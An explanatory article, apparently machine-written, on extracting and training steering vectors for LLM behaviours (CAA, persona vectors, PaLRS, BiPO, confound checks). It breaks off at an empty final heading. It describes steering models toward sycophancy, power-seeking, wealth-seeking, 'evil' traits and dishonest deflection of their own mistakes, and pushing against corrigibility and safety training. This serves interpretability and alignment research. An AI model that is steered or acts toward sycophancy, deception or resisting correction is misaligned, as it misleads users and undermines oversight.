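# Steering vectors for preferences in large language models: extracting them layer by layer and using them to control generation

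## What a steering vector is and what it means to encode a preference

A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that a researcher adds to the internal state of a large language model while the model is writing. This does not change the model's weights, the parameters it learned in training. Adding the vector can make a behaviour such as flattery, honesty or refusal more likely, and subtracting it has the opposite effect. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) presented Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with the opinion that people should eat only dessert. The model called this a great idea when they added a "sycophancy" vector. When they subtracted the vector, it declined to recommend the diet, citing the sugar, calories and fat.

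The method needs access to a model's internals, so most experiments use open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters (the dessert example comes from a 7-billion-parameter model). The results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems.

### From a token to a prediction

Suppose the prompt is "The food was". A language model first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training that represents the token. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, each embedding has 768 numbers.

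The embedding then passes through a stack of layers, twelve of them in that model. Attention, which comes first in each layer, brings in information from the current token and the tokens before it, and this is how the numbers at "was" come to carry something about food. A feed-forward network then processes each token's numbers separately. Neither component overwrites what was there before. Each computes an update and adds it, so that, in the equation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), with h(ℓ) for the numbers at one token after layer ℓ:

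h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feed-forward update

The list h(ℓ) is the token's hidden state, or activation, at that layer. The residual stream is the running sum that every layer reads from and adds to. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) explains that components in different layers and at different tokens can pass information to each other only through this stream. This matters for steering because anything added to the stream at one layer stays in the sum that all later layers read.

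After the last layer, the model computes the dot product of the final hidden state and a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary, multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. This product is the token's logit, its score as a candidate for the next token (*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions*, 2023). The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that sum to one by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. The model picks a token from these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

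Adding a vector to a model's hidden state can steer its output by changing the relative probabilities of the next token. Suppose the logit of "excellent" is one point higher than that of "terrible", which makes "excellent" about 2.7 times as probable. If we add to the final hidden state a vector whose dot product with "excellent" is two points higher than its dot product with "terrible", the gap grows to three points and the ratio to about 20. The effect is nearly this simple at the end of the network, though most models rescale the final state before computing the logits. A vector added earlier must still pass through the remaining layers, which respond nonlinearly, so its effect has to be measured experimentally.

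### Why a behaviour might be a direction

The linear representation hypothesis is the usual explanation for why a single vector can favour a whole behaviour across prompts and phrasings, rather than just one word over another. It holds that a model represents high-level concepts as directions in the space of its hidden states. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "furriness" as an example. If a hidden state lies far along the furriness direction, the model at that layer is representing its input as strongly involving fur. The hidden state for a text about cats will lie far along that direction and many others.

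The idea is older than today's models. In early word embeddings, the step from "king" to "queen" was roughly the same as the step from "man" to "woman". But Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) note in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that one well-known set of embeddings scored 75% on one test of such analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, distinguished three things people mean when they say a model represents a concept linearly. The first is that the differences between matched pairs, such as king and queen or man and woman, all point in the same direction. The second is that a linear function can predict the concept from a hidden state. The third, which steering relies on, is that adding a vector changes the concept and leaves unrelated concepts alone. For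 example, adding the male-to-female vector to the model's representation of a context makes "queen" more probable relative to "king", but doesn't change the odds between "king" and its French equivalent "roi". They proved that these three meanings are connected under their definitions, and supported the account with experiments on a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Their theorem covers only the last layer, though, where hidden states are converted into scores for each token in the vocabulary. In experiments, linear structure tends to be clearest and steering most effective in the middle layers. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem. The case for steering in the middle layers therefore rests much more on evidence that it often works there than on the theorem.

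The strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, that every feature a network uses is a linear direction, is false. Some models represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles, which no single direction can capture. The weak form says only that some features are directions. Lee and colleagues object that nothing could refute this, since a defender can always reply that a counterexample was not one of the "some". They want each claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. A small model trained on the board game Othello shows why the choice of feature matters. Linear classifiers were only 62 to 75% accurate at reading from its hidden states whether a square held a black or a white piece. Accuracy rose to 99% when researchers tested for "mine" or "yours" instead. The model did represent the board linearly, but in terms of whose piece was on each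 square rather than its color.

The direction that best separates two kinds of text need not be the best one for steering. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read a property from hidden states, can show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it when it writes. A probe may also learn to detect properties that happen to correlate with its target. For example, if French text in the data were mostly about men, a probe for gender could partly learn to detect French. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) also point out in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that a probe and a steering vector are different mathematical objects, even though a computer stores both as lists of the same length. If we multiply all values on one axis of the hidden space by ten, we must also multiply a steering vector's entry on that axis by ten to keep its effect the same, but divide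 a probe's weight by ten.

Another difficulty is that a hidden state has far fewer dimensions than the model has features to represent. The superposition hypothesis, which *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) discusses alongside the linear representation hypothesis, proposes that networks represent these features as directions that are not at right angles to each other. If so, pushing the hidden state along one direction will also move it somewhat along neighbouring ones, so we should expect some side effects.

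### Preference pairs, and three things "preference" can mean

To find a direction for a behaviour, researchers need examples that differ in that behaviour and in as little else as possible. A preference pair provides this by giving one prompt two responses, one showing the wanted behaviour and the other its opposite. Panickssery and colleagues used multiple-choice questions, most of them from a dataset by the AI company Anthropic. One question describes a plan to make the model talk less formally, with more slang, and asks whether the model agrees. Answer A accepts the change and answer B refuses it.

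The pair consists of the question followed by "A" and the same question followed by "B". Here the wanted behaviour is corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction, so "A" is the positive response. Pairs can also consist of free text. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) pairs a glowing response to a request for a short restaurant review with a damning one.

Nothing in such a pair says whose preference it records, and the literature uses the word in at least three senses.

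Rater preference is human judges' choice of the better of two responses to a prompt, and developers train models on these choices. User preference is a style or attitude that a particular person wants from the model, such as blunt answers or a cautious view of money. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) study user preference in *Personalized Steering of Large Language Models*. Each example in their data has a question, a response with the target behaviour and a response with the opposite behaviour, and neither response has to be better in general.

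Model preference is the option the model itself tends to choose. Xu and colleagues measure it by subtracting the log probability the model gives one response from the log probability it gives the other. On held-out corrigibility questions like the one about slang, Panickssery and colleagues found that the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat gave the corrigible answer an average probability of 0.57. Adding their vector raised the figure to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the figure to 0.45. These probabilities measure how likely the model is to give an answer, so they can't establish whether anything in the model resembles wanting.

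What users like, what raters reward and what the model chooses can easily differ. A user may enjoy flattery that careful raters would mark down, and hurried raters may reward it. A vector built from rater data encodes the raters' choices, including their mistakes. It is evidence about the model's own choices only if adding it changes what the model chooses.

### How training on preferences works: the DPO loss

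Steering is not the main way in which developers give models rater preferences. They do it by changing the weights. A base model has learned to predict text from a large corpus; an aligned model has had further training on human preferences or instructions. The established recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a separate reward model to the raters' choices and then trains the language model to earn a high reward. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to do without the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, takes a prompt x, the preferred response y_w and the dispreferred response y_l, and minimises this loss:

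L = −E[ log σ( β log( π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x) ) − β log( π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x) ) ) ]

π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model being trained, with weights θ, gives to response y after prompt x. π_ref(y | x) is the same probability under a frozen reference model, usually a copy of the model from before this training began. The logarithm of the ratio π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) measures how much training has changed the response's probability, and is positive if the probability rose and negative if it fell. Subtracting the log ratio for y_l from the log ratio for y_w gives a margin. The constant β scales this margin, and a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference.

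The logistic function σ maps the scaled margin to a number between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired choices, this number is the probability that a rater would pick y_w. The negative logarithm makes the loss small when that probability is near 1, and E averages the loss over all pairs in the dataset.

With β set to 1 for simplicity, both ratios are 1 before training, so the margin is 0, σ of the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred response and halves that of the other, σ rises to 0.8 and the loss falls to 0.22. Each training step raises the probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with the most weight on pairs that the model ranks in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues, who experimented with models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model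 degenerate.

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the two responses, so the preferred response can become less probable as long as the dispreferred one falls further. DPO therefore teaches the model a contrast between two responses. A steering vector is also a contrast, which may be why researchers have connected the two. Cao and colleagues adapted the DPO loss to train a steering vector instead of the model's weights, and some researchers now argue that DPO itself does little more than add a steering vector.

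### Early history and the steering equation

The first steering vectors were meant to make a model produce an exact sentence. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, traces them to 2019 work on recurrent networks, the type of language model that transformers replaced. Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022), in *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, applied the idea to transformers and coined the term. They used gradient descent to find vectors that made a frozen GPT-2 with 117 million parameters reproduce a chosen sentence almost perfectly. They also showed that the average difference between vectors for positive and negative reviews could flip a sentence's sentiment. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, dropped the optimisation and subtracted the activations for one prompt, such as "Hate",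 from those for another, such as "Love".

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, used steering to make models more truthful, shifting only the attention heads (separate units within attention) whose outputs best distinguished true answers from false ones. On a benchmark of common misconceptions, this raised the share of truthful answers from Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of Meta's LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%. Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, combined reading and controlling concepts such as honesty and power-seeking into one research area. Panickssery and colleagues (often cited as "Rimsky et al.") averaged over hundreds of preference pairs to reduce noise, and tested both adding and subtracting the vectors in chat models already trained with RLHF.

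Apart from the work on attention heads, which makes the change one step earlier, the operation has settled into a single line:

h' = h + αv

Here h is the hidden state of one token at a chosen layer, v is the steering vector, and h' is what the rest of the network receives. The number α is the steering strength, also written m, λ or c in some papers. A positive α pushes the model towards the behaviour and a negative α pushes it towards the opposite. Using one vector in both ways is called bidirectional steering. A vector meant to separate preferred from dispreferred responses is called a preference direction. Xu and colleagues note that adding the vector amounts to changing a layer's bias, the constant the layer adds regardless of its input.

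The equation does not specify which vector v to use, which layer or tokens to add it to, or how large α should be. An average over pairs can differ from a vector trained on the same pairs. The theory concerns the last layer, but steering has succeeded mostly in the middle layers. Turner and colleagues add the vector at a chosen position in the prompt, while Panickssery and colleagues add it at every token after the prompt. Large values of α degrade the text, and even a moderate value can produce different levels of the behaviour from one prompt to the next because, as *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) observes, the formula does not account for how much of the behaviour the model is already showing.

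## Computing a direction by averaging activations

The most common way to get the vector v in the steering equation involves no training. A researcher runs the model on examples of a behaviour and examples of its opposite, averages the hidden states for each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. The result, called the difference in means, takes minutes to compute. Finding suitable pairs is harder, because the subtraction keeps every systematic difference between the two groups, intended or not.

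### The calculation

The procedure has four steps:

1. Write pairs of texts, one showing the behaviour and the other its opposite.
2. Run the model on both texts in each pair.
3. Record the hidden state at a chosen token, such as the last one, at every layer.
4. At each layer, average the hidden states for the positive texts, average those for the negative texts, and subtract.

This gives one candidate vector per layer. As a toy example, suppose a model's hidden states had only three numbers and we had two pairs. The positive texts give (2, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 1), and the negative texts give (1, 1, 0) and (1, 2, 1). Then

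v = (2.5, 1, 0.5) − (1, 1.5, 0.5) = (1.5, −0.5, 0)

The first number is higher for the positive text in both pairs, and v captures this. The third number is 0 for both texts in the first pair and 1 for both texts in the second, so the subtraction removes it. It might represent the topic, such as food in one pair and politics in the other. The −0.5 comes entirely from the second pair. It could be part of the behaviour or an accident of wording, and two pairs are too few to tell. Over hundreds of pairs, accidental differences tend to average out, but a difference that recurs in every pair remains.

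Subtracting within each pair first and then averaging gives the same v. Pairing still matters because it puts the same topics in both groups. Without the second negative text, the negative average would be (1, 1, 0) and v would become (1.5, 0, 0.5), which includes the topic.

### Contrastive activation addition

Contrastive activation addition (CAA), the method of Panickssery and colleagues, applies this calculation to multiple-choice questions like the one about using more slang. Its formula is

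v_L = (1/|D|) Σ [ a_L(p, c₊) − a_L(p, c₋) ]

D is the set of questions, and |D| is the number of questions in it. Each question p includes its two answer options. c₊ is the letter of the option that shows the behaviour, and c₋ is the other letter. a_L is the hidden state at layer L, read at the answer letter.

The two texts in a pair are identical up to that letter, so they can't differ in topic, wording or length. The activations at a single letter can still represent a behaviour, because attention brings in information from the option the letter stands for. When the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat continued the text after each letter, it typically justified that answer, even if this meant agreeing with a user it would normally have contradicted.

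The two examples in each pair also differ in their answer letter. To look for the letter's influence, Panickssery and colleagues plotted the hidden states in two dimensions using principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. The points always separated by letter. From about a third of the way through the layers they also separated by behaviour, as they should if the dataset captures it. For refusal in the 7-billion-parameter model, this second separation appeared suddenly at layer 10. The letter's contribution averages to zero if the answer showing the behaviour is A in half the questions and B in the other half, but it stays in the vector if that answer is always A.

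Their datasets ranged from 290 pairs for corrigibility to 1,000 for sycophancy and hallucination. Computing each vector took less than five minutes on one graphics card, since the model only has to process the texts. They also rescaled the vectors for different behaviours to a common length, so that a given value of α would change the activations by the same amount for each behaviour.

Other researchers use the same subtraction but build the pairs differently. *Persona Non Grata* (2026) uses 200 pairs of sentences for each of five personality traits, matched for length, topic and sentence structure, and takes the activations at the last token. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) uses about 50 pairs per behaviour. Both halves of a pair come from the same prompt and template, but one expresses the behaviour and the other suppresses it. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) is designed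 to shift a model between words such as "bank" and "treasury". Both prompts in a pair contain clues that fit either word, such as "money" and "finance", but they differ in clues that fit only one, such as "teller" and "bonds".

### Persona vectors

Answer letters suit questions with two options, but traits such as empathy show mainly in how a model writes. *Persona Vectors*, by Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), therefore takes hidden states from responses the model wrote, and uses the resulting vectors to monitor and control traits such as evil, sycophancy and hallucination. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait as input.

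*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (2026) describes the original method. Given the trait description, a strong language model writes five pairs of opposed system prompts (instructions the target model receives before the conversation), forty questions, and a scoring guide for a judge, which is another language model. Half of the questions are used to extract the vector and half to test it. The target model answers each question ten times under each prompt, so the twenty extraction questions yield up to 1,000 responses on each side. The judge scores every response for the trait, and only responses whose scores match their prompts are kept.

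Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), who use the recipe in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control* on models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, write the remaining steps as a formula:

s₊ = (1/|D₊|) Σ [ (1/T) Σ h_t ],  v = s₊ − s₋

The inner sum adds up the hidden states h_t over the T tokens of one response, leaving out the prompt. The outer sum runs over the responses in D₊, the positive-side responses that passed the judge's filter. s₋ is computed the same way for the negative side.

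Asking the same questions on both sides removes differences in topic. Using five versions of each system prompt reduces the effect of any one prompt's wording. Dividing by T gives long and short responses equal weight. The judge's filter removes responses that don't follow the system prompt, such as a kind answer from a model told to be cruel, which would bring the two averages closer together.

These measures can leave unwanted differences between the two sets of responses. If cruel answers tend to be short, the vector may still encode brevity, because dividing by T gives each response equal weight but doesn't make short and long responses alike. The model also has the system prompt in its context while it writes, so the vector may partly encode having received an odd instruction. The filter can also unbalance the topics, as losing one text did in the toy example. If the model refuses to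 be cruel whenever a question concerns children, the filter will remove those responses from the cruel set only.

Researchers must also choose which tokens to take activations from. *Persona Matters* (2026) computes three versions of each vector, using the average over the prompt, the average over the response, and the last token of the prompt. Its experiments use the response average. Chen and colleagues had earlier compared response averages with prompt-based alternatives and also chose the response average.

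Later versions of the recipe often use far fewer responses. *Neural Transparency* (2025) generates 400 per trait from a 3-billion-parameter Llama, and keeps those that the judge scores above 50 for positive prompts or below 50 for negative prompts. *Persona Matters* also requires a coherence score of at least 50 out of 100. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* uses twelve fixed questions, one response to each prompt and no judge. Two "persona vectors" for the same trait can therefore be computed from very different amounts of data.

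### Classifier weights as the direction

A difference in means depends only on the centres of the two groups. A classifier also takes into account how the groups spread and overlap. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) train a logistic regression to distinguish honest responses from dishonest ones by their average hidden state h:

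P(honest | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss, w is a list of learned weights and b is a constant. The weights point in the direction in which the predicted probability of honesty rises fastest. To turn them into a steering vector, the researchers set the length of w to 1 and multiply it by Δμ, the distance between the centres of the two groups along that direction:

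v = Δμ · w / ‖w‖

With this scaling, a steering strength of α = 1 moves a hidden state by the difference between the average activations for dishonest and honest responses.

The pairs in their honesty data match closely. Each of 50 scenarios puts the model in a role in which it has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asks about it. The two system prompts differ only in a final instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The model writes both responses.

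In the toy example, the first number alone separates the groups, since it is at least 2 for the positive texts and 1 for the negative ones. Logistic regression with no penalty on large weights would converge to the direction (1, 0, 0), which leaves the widest margin between the groups. The groups' centres are 1.5 apart along this direction, so v = (1.5, 0, 0). Unlike the difference in means, this vector does not include the −0.5 that came from a single pair.

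The two methods often give similar directions on real data. Herbster and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the classifier direction and the CAA direction, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Averaged over layers, the similarity was 0.99 for compassion and 0.94 for honesty in Llama 3.3 70B. In Qwen3.6 27B, it was 0.98 for compassion but only 0.80 for honesty, an angle of about 37 degrees. The honest and dishonest responses overlapped more in that model, and the classifier's boundary had rotated to separate them better. The researchers suggest that classifiers may be preferable in such cases.

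That is plausible, but the angles don't show which vector steers better. Another reason for caution is that rescaling an axis of the hidden space changes probes and steering vectors in opposite ways, as Yao, Li and Liu point out. The difference in means changes as a steering vector should, but an unpenalised classifier's weights change as a probe's do, so the direction they give depends on the scale of the axes. But unlike averaging, the classifier provides a threshold between the groups, which Herbster and colleagues use to decide which tokens to steer.

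### PaLRS: from preference data to a vector

*Toward Preference-aligned Large Language Models via Residual-based Model Steering* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025) applies the difference in means to the kind of data developers use for DPO. Its method, PaLRS, takes 100 pairs of chosen and rejected responses to mathematics or programming questions, where the chosen response is usually the correct one. La Cava and Tagarelli favour the difference in means partly because Nora Belrose proved that no linear method has a lower worst-case error in recovering a linearly encoded concept.

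The model receives the responses without the questions, so that the questions don't dilute the signal. The hidden states are read at the template tokens that mark the end of the input and the start of the model's reply, because by then the model has processed the whole text. Each of these positions, at each layer between 30% and 90% of the model's depth, gives a candidate vector r.

To choose among the candidates, PaLRS computes the dot product of each r with μ₊, the average hidden state for the chosen responses at that layer. It selects the candidate with the largest positive dot product and scales it to the length of μ₊. In the toy example, μ₊ is (2.5, 1, 0.5) and its dot product with v is 3.25. The lengths of v and μ₊ are about 1.58 and 2.74, so scaling v gives (2.60, −0.87, 0).

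This rule takes little compute, but it doesn't test whether a candidate direction separates chosen from rejected responses that weren't used to compute it. It also tends to favour later layers, because the norms of hidden states grow with depth, as Panickssery and colleagues note.

La Cava and Tagarelli compared PaLRS with DPO and with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model. They tested five models on reduced versions of two benchmarks, GSM8K for school mathematics and HumanEval for programming. They ran both DPO and SimPO with 100, 1,000 and 10,000 pairs and used the best result for the comparison. The gains in the last two columns are relative, so 10% could mean a rise from 0.50 to 0.55.

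| Model | Mathematics: unsteered → PaLRS | Code: unsteered → PaLRS | Gain over DPO and SimPO, mathematics | Gain over DPO and SimPO, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B | 0.34 → 0.41 | 0.38 → 0.48 | tie with SimPO | 12% |
| Llama 3B | 0.62 → 0.70 | 0.60 → 0.67 | 13% | 10% |
| Llama 8B | 0.72 → 0.82 | 0.78 → 0.80 | 10% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.45 → 0.53 | 0.15 → 0.23 | 29% | 28% |
| OLMo 7B | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.52 → 0.60 | 2% | 9% |

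For example, the steered Llama 1B correctly answered a question about the average age of Mia, who is 40, and Emma, who is 16 years older. The unsteered model took Emma's age to be 16 and answered 28, while the steered model worked out that Emma was 56 and answered 48. PaLRS was also much faster than DPO. For Llama 8B on mathematics, it took about 25 seconds, compared with 2,444 seconds for DPO.

These results are good evidence that 100 preference pairs can yield a useful direction, but much weaker evidence that steering beats DPO. The comparison favours steering because La Cava and Tagarelli used grid search to choose the best random seed (which determines the 100 pairs), token position, layer and strength, while DPO and SimPO had one fixed set of training settings for each amount of data. It therefore compares the best of many steering settings with the best of three training runs, and a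 user who had to repeat the search would need far more than 25 seconds. The reduced benchmarks also have an average error of up to 2%, which is close to OLMo's gain in mathematics. All five models had already had some instruction or preference training, so the results concern what steering adds to a finished model.

### When the pairs differ in the wrong thing

A confound is a property that differs between the two groups along with the behaviour. Averaging more pairs doesn't remove its effect, because it shifts the activation difference in the same direction in every pair.

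*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) deliberately introduces a confound to test vectors computed as the average activation for a concept minus the average for all the data, with no matched negatives. For ten concepts, it compares a balanced set of examples with a set of equal size in which about 90% come from a single group of topics. With the skewed set, the steering score fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The vector's cosine similarity with the direction of the over-represented topic was 0.849, so it had become mostly a topic vector. Removing the component along the topic direction raised the score to 0.583. This requires knowing the confound, but a method that estimates unwanted variation without topic labels reached 0.543.

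Answer letters can cause the same problem. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs of situations that differ in one detail. For example, cooking on a boat is taboo for the engineer and expected of the chef. Every prompt lists the options as A for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, and the researchers read the hidden state just before the answer. A vector from taboo to expected could therefore represent "socially expected" or "answer C".

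To find out which, they kept the vector fixed and reassigned the letters. With the original lettering, steering raised the log ratio of the target answer's probability to its opposite's by 4.63 more than random vectors did, which multiplies the ratio by about 100. Under the five other letterings, the shift towards the original letter was between 3.00 and 4.13. The shift towards the original meaning ranged from −0.97 to 2.18, and under two letterings the vector steered away from the intended meaning.

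These figures are averages over four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the pattern doesn't hold in every case. In Qwen2.5 7B, the effect followed the meaning more than the letter. The average effect also followed the meaning on a dataset of judgements about whether actions are good or bad, with vectors from earlier layers in three of the models. Two of the original CAA vectors, for hallucination and refusal, kept 94 to 110% of their effect when Gao and colleagues swapped A and B, so those vectors did more than favour a letter.

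Taking the hidden state from before the question and options removed 98% of the letter effect, but the resulting vector had very little effect of any kind. It worked better to extract a vector under each of the six possible letterings and average them, so that the letters cancel. Llama and Gemma then followed the meaning more than the letter, while Mistral still leaned slightly towards the letter. Averaging reduced the gain under the original lettering from 4.62 to 1.26, but raised the gain from 2.85 to 3.91 when the models had to answer in words.

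A steering vector can also encode a label because of the model's mistakes. Suppose a researcher wants a vector for good reasoning on a task where the model decides whether one sentence entails or contradicts another, and subtracts the average activations on wrong answers from those on right ones. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) explains that if most of the errors are on contradictions, the vector will be roughly the average for entailment minus the average for contradiction. Adding it may then favour one label regardless of what the sentences mean. Replacing the averages with principal component analysis led to the same failure, which suggests that the problem is in the data. Possible remedies are to balance the two labels among the right and wrong answers, or to swap the labels in the template.

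### How to notice a bad direction

One basic check is to replace v with a random vector of the same length. If the random vector changes the behaviour as much as v does, the effect comes from disturbing the model and not from v's direction. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, a random direction moved the judge's score by only about 0.007, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, although this was a small test with one random seed.

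Another check is to shuffle the labels by swapping the positive and negative texts in a random half of the pairs, then compute the vector again. The examples and the procedure stay the same, but the labels no longer track the behaviour. Swapping the second toy pair turns v into (−0.5, 0.5, 0), and over hundreds of pairs a consistent difference would nearly cancel. If a shuffled vector steers as well as the real one, the real vector's effect does not depend on correct labels.

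*How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) ran both checks on CAA vectors and added a third control, random directions that disrupted the model's output on unrelated prompts as much as the CAA vectors did. On test items that weren't used to compute the vectors, CAA had an average gain of 0.124, while all three controls stayed near zero.

A confounded vector can pass all of these tests. A vector for "answer C" will beat random directions, and it will lose its effect when the labels are shuffled, because shuffling also separates the letter from the label. It will also work on held-out pairs that use the same lettering, which is how the vectors of Gao and colleagues scored 4.63. Held-out pairs are more useful if they break the suspected link by reassigning the letters, changing the topic or asking for an answer in free text.

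Testing what a vector encodes means deciding in advance what else it might encode. *From Geometry to Behavior* (2026) tests a vector meant to make the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 explain things by analogy. Because the vector might merely have made the text simpler, the paper also applies it to creative writing prompts that do not invite analogies. The outputs grew from 49 to 57 tokens on average and contained more analogies, with no loss of fluency, which counts against the idea that the vector only simplifies text. Subtracting the vector on prompts that do invite analogies lowered the analogy score from 3.22 to 2.41.

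## Training a direction on preference pairs

The difference in means measures how a model's hidden states differ while it reads two kinds of text. Researchers compute it without testing whether adding the resulting vector makes the model write the first kind. They can instead treat the entries of v as parameters and train them to make the desired responses more probable. The model's weights stay fixed, so the result is still a single vector in the steering equation. However, training takes hours rather than minutes, and the result depends heavily on the training objective.

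### Where an averaged vector fell short

Cao and colleagues developed their method after noticing that a model steered with a CAA vector can still generate text that opposes the target behavior. In one question from CAA's wealth-seeking dataset, the user has found buried gold worth billions. Option A is to claim it without telling anyone, and option B is to notify the authorities. Cao and colleagues gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat this question followed by "A" and added the wealth-seeking CAA vector. The model then generated a refusal to recommend claiming the wealth in secret, with an emphasis on integrity and honesty.

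CAA computes its vector from the hidden state at the answer letter. Cao and colleagues concluded that this state may not accurately represent how the model will behave when it generates text.

Panickssery and colleagues had found that the same model typically justified whichever letter it was given. The two findings are compatible, because Cao and colleagues saw the mismatch especially where the chosen option was unethical. But Cao and colleagues don't report how often the mismatch occurred for wealth-seeking, and the vector may have pointed in the right direction but been too weak to overcome the model's safety training. A better test is whether a vector trained on the model's output steers its writing more effectively.

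### Deriving BiPO from the DPO loss

Their method, bi-directional preference optimization (BiPO), adapts the DPO loss. The probability ratios in that loss come from RLHF, where the model π earns a reward r(x, y) minus β times its KL divergence from the reference model, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ. Rafailov and colleagues used the known form of the best solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

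Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ) + β log Z(x)

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response. But the Bradley–Terry model needs only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. The Z(x) terms cancel in that difference, leaving the scaled margin in the DPO loss.

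BiPO keeps the margin and changes the two models being compared. The trainable model is now the frozen language model with v added at layer L, and the reference is the same model without v. If π(y | x; v) is the probability of a response when v is added, the loss becomes

L(v) = −E[ log σ( β log( π(y_T | x; v) / π(y_T | x) ) − β log( π(y_O | x; v) / π(y_O | x) ) ) ]

Here y_T is the response that shows the target behaviour and y_O the one that shows its opposite. Both are complete responses to an open question, with no answer letters, so v has to change the probability of whole passages. Training adjusts only v, which has 4,096 entries in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

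The theory behind DPO only partly applies to BiPO. DPO's formula for the best solution assumes that training can reach any distribution over responses, but BiPO trains one vector at one layer, which can reach very few of them. Training therefore optimizes for the best compromise that a single vector allows.

So far the loss trains v to work when it is added. Because the later layers are nonlinear, subtracting v need not have the opposite effect. Cao and colleagues therefore introduce a random sign d, which is +1 or −1 with equal probability:

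L(v) = −E[ log σ( dβ log( π(y_T | x; dv) / π(y_T | x) ) − dβ log( π(y_O | x; dv) / π(y_O | x) ) ) ]

When d = +1, the loss is unchanged. When d = −1, the model runs with v subtracted, and the d in front of β reverses the margin, so the loss falls when the opposite response becomes more likely relative to the target response. This trains −v to represent the opposite behaviour. While v is tiny, adding and subtracting it have almost exactly opposite effects, so both signs produce nearly the same update. The sign begins to matter once v is long enough that its effects on the later layers are no longer nearly opposite.

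### The algorithm

The training loop is short:

1. Set every entry of v to zero.
2. Draw a small batch of preference pairs.
3. Draw d, once for the whole batch.
4. Compute the log probability of both responses in each pair, first with dv added to the layer-L hidden state of every token and then without it.
5. Put these log probabilities into the loss and average over the batch.
6. Calculate how the loss would change with each entry of v, and use AdamW, a standard optimiser, to adjust v so that the loss falls.
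7. Repeat steps 2 to 6 for a fixed number of updates and return v.

Cao and colleagues trained on one graphics card, using batches of four pairs, a β of 0.1 and a learning rate of 0.0005. They trained at layer 15 of Llama 2 Chat and layer 13 of Mistral 7B, the layers where CAA worked best. For power-seeking, they had 642 training pairs and went through them 20 times with Llama 2, or about 3,200 updates.

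The loss does not fix the length of v, so training sets a default steering strength as well as a direction. Setting α = 1 applies v at the length it had when training stopped.

### The loss in numbers

Suppose β is 0.1, as in these experiments, and that we follow one pair. The changes in log probability below are invented.

| Vector applied | Change for target response | Change for opposite response | Scaled margin | σ | Loss |
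|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (v = 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| +v | +4 | −6 | 0.1 × (4 + 6) = 1.0 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| −v | −5 | +3 | −0.1 × (−5 − 3) = 0.8 | 0.690 | 0.371 |

Training starts in the top row. By the time v has the effects in the other two rows, the average loss over both signs is 0.342. Without the d in front of β, the last margin would be −0.8 and its loss 1.171, so training would penalize −v for having the effect we want. If +v worked but −v changed nothing, the loss for d = −1 would stay at 0.693 until v changed so that −v worked too.

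A rise of 4 in log probability makes a response about 55 times as probable. In a response of 50 tokens, this requires each token to become only about 8% more probable on average.

As with DPO, the loss can fall while both responses become less probable. The loss for +v would also be 0.313 if the log-probability of the target response fell by 2 and that of the opposite response fell by 12. The lost probability would have gone to other text, which may be nonsense.

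### What BiPO achieved

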